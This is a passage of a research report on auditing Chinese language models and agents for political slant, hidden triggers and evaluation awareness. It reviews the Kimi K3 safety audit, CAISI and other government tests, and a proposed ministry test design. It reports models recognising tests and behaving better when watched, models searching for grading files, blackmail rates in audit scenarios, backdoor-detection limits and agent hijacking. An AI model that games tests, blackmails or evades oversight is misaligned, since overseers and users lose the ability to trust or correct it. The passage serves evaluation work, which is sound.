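Model size is a further problem. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as the largest model in the table. Khilar cites an earlier weight-based detector that separated clean from altered models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, when guessing would score 0.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that Microsoft's scanner cannot certify a large frontier model. It adds that the scanner doesn't inspect an agent's memory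 or harness, either of which could contain a conditional instruction.

A political trigger might also be a situation, such as a border dispute, rather than a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew their models' hidden behaviour and tried to recover the triggers, which were defined by meaning. They succeeded with toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. Khilar reviews proofs that, in certain kinds of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. The proofs don't cover backdoors installed by training on altered data, which all three methods in the table address.

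### Why slant is not evidence of a trigger

The published evidence of political slant does not show that anyone implanted a trigger. DeepSeek-R1 repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan when asked plainly about it, so any auditor who asks can find this behaviour. Someone who implants a trigger chooses an unusual condition so that auditors won't find the behaviour. The coding experiments come closer to evidence of a trigger, since naming a client seemed to change the quality of the code, but that has more ordinary possible explanations.

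Haselhorst and colleagues also applied their method to Chinese censorship. Qwen2.5-7B scored five standard deviations higher on politically sensitive Chinese subjects than on harmless prompts, while an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored about one higher. They concluded that the difference in Qwen came from post-training, but that their comparison couldn't show whether anyone had installed it deliberately. To establish that a model has an implanted trigger, an investigator would need at least to identify the triggering input and show that it reliably switches the behaviour.

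### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently as a result, the signs of a test work like a trigger, except that they are present in nearly every trial and absent from real work. Running more trials of the same kind therefore doesn't show how the model behaves in real work.

Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested makes models look better than they are. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Hobbhahn also describes models searching for the files that would be used to grade them.

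Current open-weight models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from deployment. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the activations of six open-weight models, including two Qwen3 models, and the probes scored above 0.7 on all six. The ability seems to grow with model size, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which covered older models of up to 70 billion parameters.

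These scores show that models can make the distinction, but not that they do so during a task or act on it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) calls the link between such internal signals and behaviour an open question.

### The Kimi K3 audit

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), from Anzen Research, measured both how K3 behaved and whether it noticed it was being tested. Agarwal put K3 through fictional workplace scenarios in which a model can choose to blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. K3 ran on Moonshot's own service with reasoning on and a filter active, and the official weights ran on another company's servers with reasoning off and no filter. Each scenario ran 100 times, and a run counted as aware only if the model explicitly stated that it was being tested.

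| Run | Stated that it was a test | Chose the harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| K3 on Moonshot's service, blackmail | 69–100%, depending on the judge | 4% |
| K3 weights hosted elsewhere, blackmail | 91% | 22–26% |
| K3 weights hosted elsewhere, leaking | 36% | 0% |
| K3 weights hosted elsewhere, murder | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, for comparison | 61% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 0% | 13% |
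| DeepSeek V4 Pro, for comparison | 1% | 98% |

Recognising the test evidently didn't stop K3 from blackmailing in about a quarter of the runs outside Moonshot's service. DeepSeek almost never mentioned a test and nearly always chose the harmful act. An auditor therefore can't use a model's awareness rate to correct its misconduct rate.

K3 may also have recognised these particular scenarios. In the 100 traces that Agarwal read by hand, K3 named the published test in 42 and Anthropic, which created it, in 53. K3's training data probably included descriptions of the test, so K3 might be much less likely to identify a new task about Indonesian procurement as a test.

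The awareness figure also depends on the grader. Agarwal found awareness in all 100 traces, GPT-5.4 in 93 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 73. Because Agarwal marked every trace as aware, the comparison measures how many aware traces the two models missed, but not how often they would flag a trace with no awareness.

The two K3 setups differ in host, reasoning and filter, so the rise in blackmail can't be attributed to any one of them. The filter clearly affects refusals, since K3 refused 70 percent of harmless requests on Moonshot's service and 4 percent on the other. By the rule of three, zero murders in 100 runs puts the rate below about 3 percent for that scenario and setup. But K3 wrote in 98 percent of those runs that it was being tested, so a ministry can learn little from that limit about a model that treats the situation as real. The audit used single prompts without tools and included no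 tests of political slant.

### Political questions that look like tests

Political questions with only two permitted answers made Ozerov's models reason more about what a tester expected, perhaps because such questions look a lot like exam questions. No published study seems to measure how much this awareness changes the models' political answers.

A different answer in a forced-choice format doesn't by itself show that a model has noticed a test. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) tried 300 configurations of the Political Compass Test on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and found that even the phrasing of the instructions significantly influenced their positions on the compass. The study didn't measure whether the models were aware of being tested.

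It isn't clear whether noticing a test would make a Chinese model more or less likely to repeat a state narrative. The model might hide the narrative from a foreign auditor. But China's own standard tests models with banks of political questions, so a model trained to pass might be more likely to give the official answer when a prompt resembles one of those questions. This would fit Ozerov's finding that Chinese models leaned less towards China inside a coding harness, though that finding has several other possible explanations.

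### What realistic tasks and inspection can do

An auditor can remove the most obvious signs of a test by using real past requests, real documents and the harness that staff will use. But models react to different cues, so a task that one model accepts as real may look staged to another. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, *EvalDetectBench* found that GPT-5.4 more often based its judgment on the underlying work, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated explicit signs of an evaluation as decisive.

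Sensitive material can look staged too. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, researchers gave Kimi K2.5 an office task in which one file described surveillance. The model blew the whistle in 65 percent of runs, and in none when the researchers replaced the surveillance content with something mundane. The swap shows that the content caused the behaviour, but not whether the model took it for real wrongdoing or for bait, so the researchers checked separately whether the model was aware of being tested.

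The same problem can distort paired tasks. If a briefing on Xinjiang looks more like a test than one on Turkmenistan, the model may behave better than usual only on the Xinjiang briefing, and the measured gap will be wrong. The auditor can ask several models, in separate conversations, how much each version resembles a test, and rewrite the pairs in which one version seems more like a test than the other.

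The auditor can set aside runs whose reasoning traces mention a possible test and see whether the result changes, though those runs may differ from the rest in other ways. A trace that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized one, because probes can find a distinction between testing and real use inside a model even when it writes nothing about it.

An auditor who has the weights can suppress the model's internal signal for "this is a test" and repeat the task. If the model then becomes more slanted, the first result was too favourable. If nothing changes, the auditor may have suppressed the wrong signal. Frank's attempts to switch off censorship show that changing activations can damage a model's answers, so a worse result may come from that damage.

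Watching a model's activations during real work avoids the need to guess the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with scores above 0.99, even though the probes' training examples didn't reveal the trigger. But researchers had planted an obvious behaviour in those models, and a probe might not react at all to an agent that merely softens a paragraph about one country.

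## Evaluations that governments have already commissioned or run

Governments have mostly tested Chinese models for political slant by asking them questions and reading the answers. The United States has published scores, Taiwan and Estonia have published conclusions and sample answers, and Sweden has paid an outside research group to investigate. None of these governments seems to have published a search for political triggers. The closest any of this work comes to testing an agent is testing a chatbot with web access.

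### CAISI's narrative benchmark

The first American evaluations were private. A July 2025 Reuters story, carried by The Standard as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, described a memo about tests by the State and Commerce Departments. Officials gave Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 standard lists of questions in Chinese and English, then recorded whether each model engaged with the question and, if so, how closely its answer followed Beijing's talking points. According to the memo, the Chinese models followed those talking points significantly more often than American models did, and each new version of a Chinese model showed more signs of censorship.

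CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The political part consisted of 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI checks the answers against "narrative flags", which mark claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. A model's score is the average percentage of those claims that its answers align with.

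NIST reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists scores of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, the newest of the three DeepSeek models. The American models scored 2 to 3 percent.

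In English, V3.1 was only two or three points worse than the American models. If each score were the share of the 190 answers that repeated a party narrative, V3.1 would have failed nine or ten questions in English and an American model four to six, a difference that chance could easily produce. In Chinese, V3.1 would have failed about 23, which chance is much less likely to explain. The fourfold figure probably comes mostly from the answers in Chinese and from R1-0528, a more heavily censored DeepSeek model in the same evaluation.

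The scoring rule could also rate a refusal as favorably as an honest reply, because a model that refuses to answer repeats no talking points. The memo's method avoids this by recording separately whether the model engaged.

### A changed benchmark for Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI used the benchmark again on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model aligned with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, with minimal alignment in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI called the model highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in the other three languages.

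NIST warns against concluding from Kimi's 26 percent and V3.1's 12 percent that Kimi was twice as slanted in Chinese, because CAISI had added both questions and narrative flags since the DeepSeek report. For example, a hypothetical answer that repeats one of four flagged claims scores 25 percent. If CAISI added four more flags, the same answer would score 12.5 percent if it matched none of them and 37.5 percent if it matched two. Adding questions can also raise or lower the average, depending on how sensitive the new subjects are.

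Comparisons within the expanded test are sound because CAISI also ran older models on it. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as R1-0528, which NIST described as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. DeepSeek released V3.1 after R1-0528, so the steady increase the memo described did not continue with V3.1.

CAISI seems to have published no political score for any newer model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports ability and cost. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covers capabilities, security and safeguards. Neither contains a censorship test or a reason for omitting one. Later that month, CAISI and its British counterpart assessed Kimi K3, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concerns hacking ability.

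The omission is odd, because CAISI's mandate under President Trump's AI Action Plan covers "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI. CAISI may have stopped running the benchmark, or it may still run it without publishing the results. Either way, a ministry choosing between 2026 models has CAISI scores only for their predecessors.

### The Swedish-funded study

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, funded a study by the China Media Project, a group that researches Chinese media. The study, *Guided Intelligence* by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, including firms outside China that had built on Chinese models. It concluded that none of the ten was completely free of "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's term for steering public opinion.

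Colville and colleagues distinguish hard from soft propaganda. Hard propaganda is a short, firm statement of the official line, usually without the headings and lists that chatbots often use. It relies on slogans, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, and dismisses contrary facts as lies. Soft propaganda looks like an ordinary answer. When they asked how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, DeepSeek gave no figure, on the grounds that it should avoid speculation, and instead described the government's "swift" response.

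Colville and colleagues also tested more languages than CAISI did, and found that results were not consistently worst in Chinese. Qwen3 aggressively defended China's actions in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. The older Qwen2.5 listed criticisms of China's international reputation in English, Malay and Vietnamese, but not in Thai or Hindi.

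The study is qualitative and gives no overall rates. The researchers asked a question three times only if they had reasonable doubts about the first answer, so they could have missed a model that answered well once and badly the next time. "None completely free" is also a very demanding standard. All ten companies made Chinese models or built on them, so the finding has no American or European baseline. Other audits have found American and French models repeating Beijing's line too.

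Qwen3's list of rules for answering questions about China also comes from this group, but the researchers elicited it in a leading way. They wrote the opening of the model's reasoning trace: "I need to remember my fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China." They then began a numbered list, which pushed the model to produce rules whether or not it had any.

The part of the study most relevant to agents compares two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking. The version on Hugging Face, without web access, followed Chinese government narratives on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The chatbot on Moonshot's international website, which could search the web, gave balanced answers on some of the same subjects, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began to use international material, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

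Web access also introduced a less visible slant. When asked for Uyghur cultural preservation programmes, the version without web access recommended none. The online version listed a "South Xinjiang Study Tour" first in all six trials, but never mentioned that one of the two institutions behind it was Beijing Normal University, which has worked with the Xinjiang authorities on international publicity. Similar requests about Tibet and Taiwan produced several international sources. Colville and colleagues think access to outside information explains most of the difference between the versions, but Moonshot's website also adds its own training and filter, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of search.

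CAISI found this model relatively uncensored in English. Both findings can be right, because CAISI averaged over a large set of questions, while Colville and colleagues concentrated on the subjects they expected the party to care about most, some of them taken from the sample test questions in China's safety standard.

### NurAI and other derivative models

NurAI is an assistant for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia. Its maker, Zetrix AI, which also operates Malaysia's electronic government services, calls it the world's first language model aligned with Islamic law. Zetrix AI built NurAI on DeepSeek V3 with technical help from DeepSeek. Malaysia's deputy prime minister praised NurAI at its launch in August 2025.

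Colville and colleagues found that NurAI's answers depended heavily on language. On some subjects that are sensitive in China, it gave hard propaganda in English but more balanced replies, citing Western news, in Malay and Indonesian. But its Malay and Indonesian answers about China's international reputation listed only positives. In Malay, it declined to recommend any Uyghur cultural programme because involvement with certain groups "may have security implications". When asked about supporting democracy in Taiwan, it appealed to an Islamic perspective that recognises the One-China principle. An audit that searched for the party's usual slogans could easily miss that reply because it states the official position in religious language.

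NurAI gave balanced information when asked about Taiwan's history as "its own country", but when the question was misspelled as "it's own country", its answer called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. Colville and colleagues conclude that typos can make the model revert to its base training. This is possible because Zetrix probably retrained the model on tidy text. But the same researchers found that DeepSeek itself answers a sensitive question with hard propaganda most of the time and in full in a few cases, so the difference between NurAI's two answers may be ordinary variation. Asking the question fifty times with each spelling would show whether the spelling matters.

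NurAI isn't available for download, so the researchers could only test the finished product. Its slant could come from DeepSeek's weights, from Zetrix's own training, or from the documents it draws on. The only visible sources for its answers on China's human rights reputation were two Indonesian newspapers that have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media.

The study found similar traces in models that other governments support. The Japanese company Abeja, which has received 100 million yen in grants from Japan's economy ministry, builds on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about Xinjiang, its model once identified itself as Alibaba's and wrote, "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." It described the disputed Senkaku Islands as occupied by Japan when the question used only the Japanese name, but as ancient Chinese territory when the question also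 used the Chinese name. A model backed by Singapore's government and built on Qwen3 reproduced propaganda in some languages but not others.

Japan, Singapore, India, South Korea and the EU's institutions do not seem to have published any scored political tests of Chinese models or their derivatives.

Colville and colleagues want the EU to make companies disclose which base model a product uses. They point out that under the EU's AI Act, a company takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it substantially retrains a general-purpose model, but not if it deploys the model largely unchanged. Companies therefore have a legal reason to leave a slanted model as it is.

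### Estonia and Taiwan ask about themselves

Estonia's test is the clearest case of a small country testing a model on its own affairs. *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, in the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 security report, describes questioning DeepSeek in English and Chinese. DeepSeek was fairly neutral on Estonia's restoration of independence in 1991 but more evasive about more recent events. Asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, it praised the two countries' relations and mentioned no criticism. Western systems, which the service doesn't name, gave specific examples of such criticism.

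About 80 percent of one answer on Russia's invasion of Ukraine was Chinese official talking points, although the question hadn't mentioned China. The Estonian service doesn't give its questions, the model version or the number of answers, so nobody can tell how typical this was. But CEIAS found the same kind of insertion in a much larger test with a published scale, which makes the Estonian examples believable as illustrations of the problem for one country.

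Estonia's intelligence service does not report testing in Russian, although the country has a large Russian-speaking minority. A separate audit suggests that its choice of languages may have been too narrow. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the non-profit Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details.

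On 16 November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, announced the results of its inspection of five Chinese apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) reports that the bureau checked them against 15 security indicators and ten content indicators. The bureau gave the number of security violations for each app, from eight for DeepSeek to 11 for Tongyi, but gave only examples for content. All five apps stated that Taiwan is not a country, and the bureau said they avoided words such as "democracy" and "human rights".

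The bureau took its content indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center, according to the Taipei Times (2025), so it at least used a standard written by another body. But it tested phone apps, which can collect screenshots and request a user's location, and a downloaded model can't do either by itself. The political answers could also have come from each company's service-side filter rather than from the model.

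Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security tested a downloaded DeepSeek model. Its security report, *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告*, is mainly about jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. The institute tried 500 jailbreak prompts. When an attacker supplied the beginning of a dangerous text, the model resisted only 20 to 32 percent of the time.

The political part of the report offers much less evidence. The institute infers from China's Interim Measures that the model may censor itself. It includes an example and claims in the caption that the model easily gets questions about the Republic of China wrong, but gives no count of wrong answers. It also warns that the Chinese government can demand the data on a company's servers, which is not a risk for someone who runs the model in Taipei. The institute nonetheless advises against using the model for anything.

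Taiwan's government banned DeepSeek from official devices and premises over national security concerns in February 2025, nine months before the bureau announced its political findings. According to reports at the time of the announcement, no public-sector ban covered the other four apps. Four days later, the Taipei Times quoted the deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, as saying that Chinese AI applications were prohibited in all government agencies. It isn't clear whether this was a new rule or a broader reading of Taiwan's existing limits on Chinese software. Hou also called a wider ban "an option".

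### What the official tests cover

| Evaluation | Tested | Languages | Published | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | English and Chinese, later also Spanish and Arabic | Scores and method | None in the political test |
| Swedish-funded study | Models from ten companies, including derivatives | At least nine | Method and sample answers | Web access for one chatbot |
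| Estonia | DeepSeek | English and Chinese | Sample answers | None reported |
| Taiwan's security bureau | Five apps | Not stated | Security counts and sample answers | None reported for political content |
| Taiwan's cyber institute | Downloaded DeepSeek model | Not stated | Jailbreaking rates and a political example | None reported for political content |

CAISI already tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents by having the agents handle e-mail, calendars and documents in a simulated office. In 2025 it found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. CAISI could use the same office to test for political values at fairly low cost, for example by checking whether an agent summarises a report on Xinjiang as fully as one on another region, but no results from such a test have appeared.

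### Evaluators with a stake in the result

All these evaluators have reasons to want Chinese models to look bad. China claims Taiwan as its territory. Sweden's agency exists to counter foreign influence, and Estonia's intelligence service exists to warn of foreign threats. In the United States, American companies sell competing models.

NIST openly describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to "advance American leadership in AI". Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", though American AI is also foreign to a Kenyan or Indonesian official. A State Department official told Reuters that the government might publish its earlier tests to warn about Chinese models. When the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party released its own findings, Taiwan News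 reported that the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, had called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal".

Commercial competition has since intensified. In June 2026 the State Department expanded Pax Silica, an initiative to build an American-led supply chain for AI and chips, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). The US government had also put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. The Jerusalem Post quotes Christophe Grudler, a European lawmaker, as saying that the US held "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technology. In July a State Department cable gave American diplomats arguments against "AI sovereignty", the idea that countries should control their own AI.

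An evaluator's interest in the result is more likely to affect its choice of questions, comparison models and headline number than the accuracy of its scores. CAISI's benchmark flags only the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, so a model that repeated the US government's position on every dispute could score zero. The American models' low scores show that they rarely repeat the Party's narratives, but not that they are neutral. To test for neutrality, a third country would need to flag American narratives as well.

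CAISI has also published results that don't help promote American models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that none of the publicly known attacks it tried had hijacked GLM-5.2. Audits by academics with nothing to sell, such as Pan and Xu, point in the same direction as CAISI's main political finding, so that direction is well supported even if one distrusts CAISI.

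The claims about motive deserve less trust. Taiwan's bureau concluded that the apps' answers indicate control by the Chinese government, and Estonia's service concluded that Beijing aims to instil a distorted world view in the West. Chinese law and official statements give some support for both conclusions. But it's impossible to tell from the answers alone whether they come from a campaign aimed at foreigners or from a product trained to satisfy regulators at home.

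### Importers that add restrictions of their own

An importing government may also be a censor. Colville and colleagues report that models Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. The researchers also asked a model built on Qwen2.5 by a university in the United Arab Emirates about abuses in prisons that the country ran in Yemen. The model gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and stressed that the government denies wrongdoing.

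Colville and colleagues treat these cases as examples of countries using Chinese technology for their own information control. The Indian refusals fit that reading, because a Chinese developer has little reason to protect Modi. The Emirati case is less certain, because Waight and colleagues found that models in general answer more favourably in the language of a country with little press freedom. Arabic training text could therefore have produced the difference without any decision by the university. Running the same questions through the original Qwen2.5 would show how much the university's training changed the answers.

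In other cases, developers advertise the adaptation. When asked in English about Malaysia's and Indonesia's positions on gay rights, NurAI emphasised the suffering of gay people. When asked in Malay and Indonesian, it told gay people to "turn towards Allah" and reform. Colville and colleagues consider this a challenge to universal human rights, but a Malaysian official who wanted an assistant that follows Islamic law might consider it a success.

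A government's test can be competent and still miss what its citizens would most want to know. A ministry that checks an imported model only for bias toward the Chinese government will pass a model that is biased in the ministry's favor instead. Outsiders can find that bias only if they can question the adapted model themselves, and with a closed product like NurAI, the owner controls that access.

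## A test programme an importing government could run

A government that wants to test an agent on a ministry's actual work can combine steps from academic audits, company experiments and official tests. The programme described here does this, but no source proposes all of it, and its staffing figures and pass marks are estimates.

Suppose the labour ministry that earlier wanted a briefing on forced labour in cotton belongs to a mid-sized state with two official languages. A local company has offered it a research and drafting agent built on a Chinese open-weight model. The ministry tests that model alongside an American one, a French one and one from a university in its own country. The comparison shows whether a fault is specific to the Chinese model, and the other three are the alternatives if it fails.

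### Ancestry and the exact file

The ministry starts by asking the supplier, in writing, which base model it used, which other models' answers it trained on, and who compressed the result. Technicians can check the answer about the base model, because a retrained model usually keeps the original's structure and vocabulary, and most of its weights stay close to the original's. Training on another model's answers (distillation) leaves no such resemblance to that model, because the new model learns only from its text, so the ministry mostly has to rely on what the supplier says about it.

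The ministry can use a model's ancestry to decide what to compare it with, but not to predict its test results. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 answered nearly every question that R1 censored. If the parent model is available, the ministry can run the same tests on it and see what the local company's retraining changed.

The ministry then runs the exact file it would deploy, at the same level of compression. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. It also reproduced the developer's scores on two public benchmarks to check that neither the compression nor a setup mistake had degraded the model. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

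A rented service gives less certainty about which version of the model is being tested. Colville and colleagues warn that OpenRouter can switch to a host running a different version without telling the user. If the finished agent will run on the supplier's servers, the ministry should test it there as well, since a host can add a filter.

Testers sometimes turn down a model's randomness to get steadier results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make the average less precise. The ministry should test at the randomness setting its staff will use.

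### Local questions in local languages

Published question lists focus on topics that Beijing censors. They contain nothing about this state's border dispute, its debts to Chinese and American lenders, or last year's strike at a foreign-owned mine. The ministry therefore appoints perhaps eight people to write questions. It chooses supporters of different political parties, including labour lawyers, historians, a trade unionist and an employers' representative.

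Each question comes with a short list of facts that a good answer must contain, as in Pan and Xu's audit. A fact goes on the list only if experts on opposite sides accept it. Where they disagree, the grader checks whether the answer reports both positions. Some questions should embarrass the ministry, and a body outside it, such as the national audit office, should write and keep those.

Part of the set should stay secret so that no developer can train on it. NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that follows this principle. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, outside experts can contribute test sets that developers never see, and NIST runs leading models on them. A foreign ministry could ask to take part, but it would have to give its questions to another government.

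The experts should write the prompts in the official languages from the start, rather than translate them. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test in which national AI institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two open-weight models in ten languages. Machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin. Canadian reviewers also found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. A political question written for one country can likewise be irrelevant in another.

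Refusals vary by language too. Vij and colleagues found that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where they would seem impolite. A word-for-word translation of a list of English refusal phrases would probably miss some refusals in those languages.

Many of the questions should come in pairs. The cotton briefing already pairs Xinjiang with Turkmenistan. The ministry could also ask the agent about a strike at a Chinese-owned mine and one at an American-owned mine, or give it identical bids from a Chinese and a Korean supplier. The experts have to agree beforehand that both cases in each pair deserve the same treatment.

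### The ministry's own work in a sandbox

The ministry needs a sandbox to see how the agent searches, reads and drafts. This is an isolated copy of the ministry's systems where the agent's actions have no outside effect. The agent gets the harness that staff will use, real past requests, working copies of the document store and the e-mail system, and a saved collection of web pages so that every run can find the same material. E-mails it sends go to a dummy mailbox. The harness logs every tool call and stops any run that gets stuck in a loop.

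The closest official precedent is another joint exercise by the national institutes, led by Singapore. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models worked as agents with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information and did not test for political slant, but a test that did would face much the same practical problems.

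About 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English failed for technical reasons. For example, the agents kept using GitHub's normal search syntax on a simulated search tool that didn't support it. Other runs broke because someone had translated a name in the task but not in the tool. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation, at least twice for one model in English and five times for the other.

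In a political test, a broken tool could easily look like a refusal. The ministry should first get the tools working on neutral tasks, then count technical failures separately for each half of a pair.

The ministry also needs to choose one main measure before the runs begin. A simple one is whether a draft leaves out any finding in the provided documents that the experts marked as essential. Search terms, choice of sources, refusals and form entries can be secondary measures that help explain a gap.

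### How many runs are enough

Suppose that 19 percent of the drafts on neutral subjects omit an essential finding, compared with 27.2 percent on subjects sensitive in China. These are the two rates from CrowdStrike's Tibet result, and a gap of that size would matter in a ministry. The number of independent runs needed for each version of the task is

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two rates, 0.231, and d is the gap between them, 0.082. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, which means the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. The formula gives about 415 runs per version. With 250, as in CrowdStrike's experiment, the test would detect the gap a little under 60 percent of the time. To detect a gap half as large, the ministry would need roughly four times as many runs.

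Writing 415 pairs of realistic tasks is a lot of work, so the ministry will want to write fewer and run each pair several times. Repeated runs of the same pair are not independent, so each adds less information than a new pair would. To correct for this, the ministry multiplies 415 by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which gives the total number of paired runs it needs. Here m is the number of times each pair is run, and ρ measures how similar the gap between the pair's two versions is across runs, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

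| Times each task runs, per version | Tasks needed if ρ = 0.2 | Runs per version | Tasks needed if ρ = 0.5 | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 415 | 415 | 415 | 415 |
| 2 | 249 | 498 | 312 | 624 |
| 5 | 150 | 750 | 249 | 1,245 |
| 10 | 117 | 1,170 | 229 | 2,290 |

The test needs at least 83 tasks if ρ is 0.2, and at least 208 if it is 0.5, however many times each task is repeated. The true ρ can be higher still. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment with coding models, ran each task 13 times and found design effects of 2.4 to 12.4, so the 13 repeats gave only as much information as between one and about five independent runs. The ministry can estimate its own ρ from a pilot with about 30 tasks.

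Treating related questions as independent makes a result look far more certain than it is. Miller found that on one popular reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. NIST similarly distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its likely score on similar ones. Repeating the same questions mainly makes the estimate of the first more precise, but the ministry needs the second, because its staff will ask for briefings that were not in the test.

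Comparing the two versions task by task gives the ministry a more precise estimate of the gap between them, because some tasks are hard in both versions and that shared difficulty cancels out. In Miller's worked example, pairing cuts the variance by a third, which would cut the number of tasks needed by a third. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does these calculations and corrects for testing many gaps at once.

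### Checking the graders

AI models will have to grade most of the runs. In the agent exercise, one of the two model graders disagreed with people about whether a run had passed in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other disagreed in 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was lower in the earlier test of plain replies, where it peaked at 18.9 percent in Japanese and was 10.6 percent in Mandarin.

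Seah and colleagues also found that the graders were generally more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. A grader like that could produce a false difference between languages.

Even random grading errors increase the number of runs needed. If a grader gets 20 percent of all drafts wrong, whichever version they come from, a true gap of 8.2 points will appear as 4.9. The ministry would then need about 1,450 independent runs per version instead of 415.

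Asking the same grader again hardly helps. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings from one model carried as much information as one or two independent ratings, because the model repeated its mistakes. The money is better spent on a second grader from a different developer or on simplifying the question. In the agent exercise, the grader's instructions required it to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. France's institute tried a version without that question.

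For each model and language, two people with different politics should read 100 randomly chosen runs without seeing the grader's verdict or the model's name. If they often disagree with each other, the marking rules are too vague, and the ministry should fix them before blaming the grader.

### What it would cost

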